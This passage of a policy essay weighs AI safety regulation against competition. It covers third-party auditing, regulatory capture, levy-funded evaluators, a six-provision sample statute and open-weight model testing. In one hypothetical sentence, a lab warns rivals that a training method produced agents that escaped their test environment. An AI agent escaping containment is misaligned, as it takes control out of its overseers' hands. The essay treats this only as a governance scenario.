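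American laws so far contain only pieces of the scheme. Illinois requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Starting in 2029, a California law will bar unregistered auditors from conducting audits connected with state AI law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported that law and a companion bill, SB 813, while a software trade association opposed both. Fathom (2026), the group that sponsored SB 813, calls the federal FRONTIER Act the most complete national framework yet for independent verification.

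### Protection against capture

Companies have a reason to capture any agency that can block a model or license those who judge it. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, warns that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. He reviews several proposed remedies and, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, finds them insufficient or poorly developed. The same summary cites surveys in which 62 to 79 percent of the public supports AI regulation. That support adds to the risk of capture, because a company can attach a self-serving clause to a bill that most voters want.

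Metcalf's pessimism seems fair for any remedy used alone. Wei and colleagues recommend combining several, including independent funding, stricter ethics and transparency rules, and better access for civil society.

The choice of evaluator probably matters most. SB 813 lets a verifier take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The company can still consider that result when deciding whether to hire the verifier again. Anthropic's June framework would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer and let them publish their disagreements, but the developer would still hire them.

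The regulator could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Tests for bioweapons risk are harder to recheck than smokestack readings, but an agency could repeat a sample of them.

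A levy on the industry can pay for this without a yearly fight over the budget, though a regulator may hesitate to act against a company that provides much of its funding. The US Office of Thrift Supervision got its funding from fees on the savings banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual provided more than a tenth of its revenue. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to the agency in 2007, reportedly in search of gentler treatment. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency. A levy is safer if the law fixes the formula and no company can choose another regulator.

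Limits on moving between regulator and industry are difficult in AI because few people know the subject. Paul Christiano, for example, worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, founded the group from which the evaluator METR emerged, and then led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. A strict ban on such moves would have kept him out of government. It seems better to let such people in, make them sell their shares and keep them off cases about their former employer. For a year after they leave government, the law could restrict their return to any lab the regulator supervises, probably with pay, since a year away is a long time in this field.

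Public-interest seats are easy to lose during negotiations. The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission with seats for a small AI business, civil society and workers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law has no commission. It guarantees places in its working groups to safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but only asks the state to consult start-ups, unions and consumer groups "as appropriate." Engineers from rival companies may stop any one company from making its own methods compulsory, but they have less reason to object to a weak standard that suits all the companies.

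Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes that a randomly selected citizens' council choose the written values a model must follow to qualify for federal contracts. Companies could not lobby the members before they were selected, but the members would need experts to explain the choices.

Open records would help outsiders check all of this, and the most useful would be a list of every change that companies requested to a draft standard.

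### A sample statute

A law that combined these ideas might have six provisions:

1. A developer whose model shows a listed dangerous ability in a short screening must have a full test before release, whatever the company's size.
2. Duties to write plans and file reports begin at $100 million in annual AI revenue or research spending and reach full strength at $1 billion.
3. The regulator assigns the evaluator and pays for the test from a levy of 0.1 percent on each company's AI revenue above $500 million.
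4. The evaluator has 30 days. To hold the model back for longer, the regulator must persuade a court that it is dangerous.
5. The antitrust agency reviews every safety standard. The safety regulator can overrule it but must publish its reasons.
6. A large cloud company must put its model business in a separate subsidiary and serve rival developers on the same terms. If it refuses one on safety grounds, the regulator reviews the refusal within a week.

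A cloud company with $40 billion in AI revenue and its own frontier model would pay a levy of $39.5 million and could not choose its evaluator. Neither requirement would burden it much, but the access rule would, because its own lab would have to queue with everyone else's when chips ran short. The company would probably accept the safety duties and fight the access rule in court. A subsidiary is also a weaker remedy than a sale, because the same shareholders would still profit if the cloud business quietly favored its sister company.

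A new frontier developer with $50 million in revenue and $240 million in annual spending, all of it on research, would pay no levy and have fairly light paperwork. If a full test cost $5 million, the fund would cover it. But the company spends $20 million a month, so a 30-day wait would cost it four times as much as the test, which makes the deadline worth more to it than the subsidy. The fund could also pay for only a limited number of tests. If five companies had a combined $120 billion in AI revenue, the levy would raise $117.5 million, enough for 23 tests and almost nothing else.

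An open-weight lab of the same size would get the same free test, but the evaluators would also try to train its model's safeguards away. If they succeeded and the result was dangerous, the lab could not publish the weights. It could remove the dangerous knowledge and try again, or sell access through a cloud company, which would now have to serve it fairly. Selling access would keep the lab in the market as a closed competitor, but customers would lose a model that no supplier could take away from them.

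### Where the aims still collide

Better drafting can't remove that loss, because the antitrust agency could be right that blocking the weights would harm competition and the safety regulator could still be right to block them. A legislature has to decide which concern takes priority, and it could reasonably put safety first for weapons of mass destruction and competition first for lesser dangers. It would also have to accept that a Chinese lab could publish a similar model abroad. Blocking the weights might then eliminate American open-weight developers without keeping the capability from anyone determined to get it.

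Secrecy causes another conflict between safety and competition. If a cloud company refuses to serve a rival on security grounds, the rival may never see the evidence against it, because that evidence may include details that would help an attacker. SB 813 lets verifiers redact documents to protect public safety and national security, but also to protect trade secrets, which is a much easier excuse to abuse. Verifiers must describe the reason for each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years. A combined law could also give cleared staff at the antitrust agency a right to read that version.

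Labs also need to warn each other about dangers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* suggests using a government or private intermediary, because direct exchanges between competitors could break antitrust law. The intermediary could report that a training method had produced agents that escaped their test environment, and leave out release dates and prices. Even this would tell rivals something about the method, so a lab that had found a valuable but risky technique would be tempted to report it late. If the intermediary removed too much detail, its warnings would be useless.

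### Why few bills combine the two

SB 53 probably comes closest to serving both goals in the United States, since it combines safety duties with the plan for CalCompute, though CalCompute had no state money by May 2026. The European Commission's Android decision pairs access for rivals with security standards, but it is an order to one company. California's November recommendations include emergency shutdown powers and a cap on AI that designs its own successors. None of the main proposals in the governor's announcement deals with market power.

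Part of the reason is that governments divide the work. In Congress, antitrust bills go mainly to the judiciary committees and technology bills to the commerce committees, and different agencies enforce the resulting laws. Even members of the same party work separately. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for catastrophic AI risks on the same day that a House Democrat released a draft bill to help injured people sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The European Commission has an advantage because it enforces both the AI Act and the digital markets rules.

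A bill that combines safety and competition rules also attracts more opponents. OpenAI and Amazon might both accept independent testing, but Amazon would spend heavily to defeat a rule separating its cloud business from its AI models. Legislators who need votes will then be tempted to drop the competition rules, as Congress did in 1962 when it passed Kefauver's drug bill without compulsory licensing. Newspapers were covering thalidomide's victims, and it was harder to show the public the companies that had never started.

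Lawmakers could make the safety and competition halves of the law harder to separate. For example, the regulator's power to block models could expire after five years unless the access rules were in force. Safety advocates would then have a strong reason to defend the competition provisions, though they would risk losing the power they care about most.
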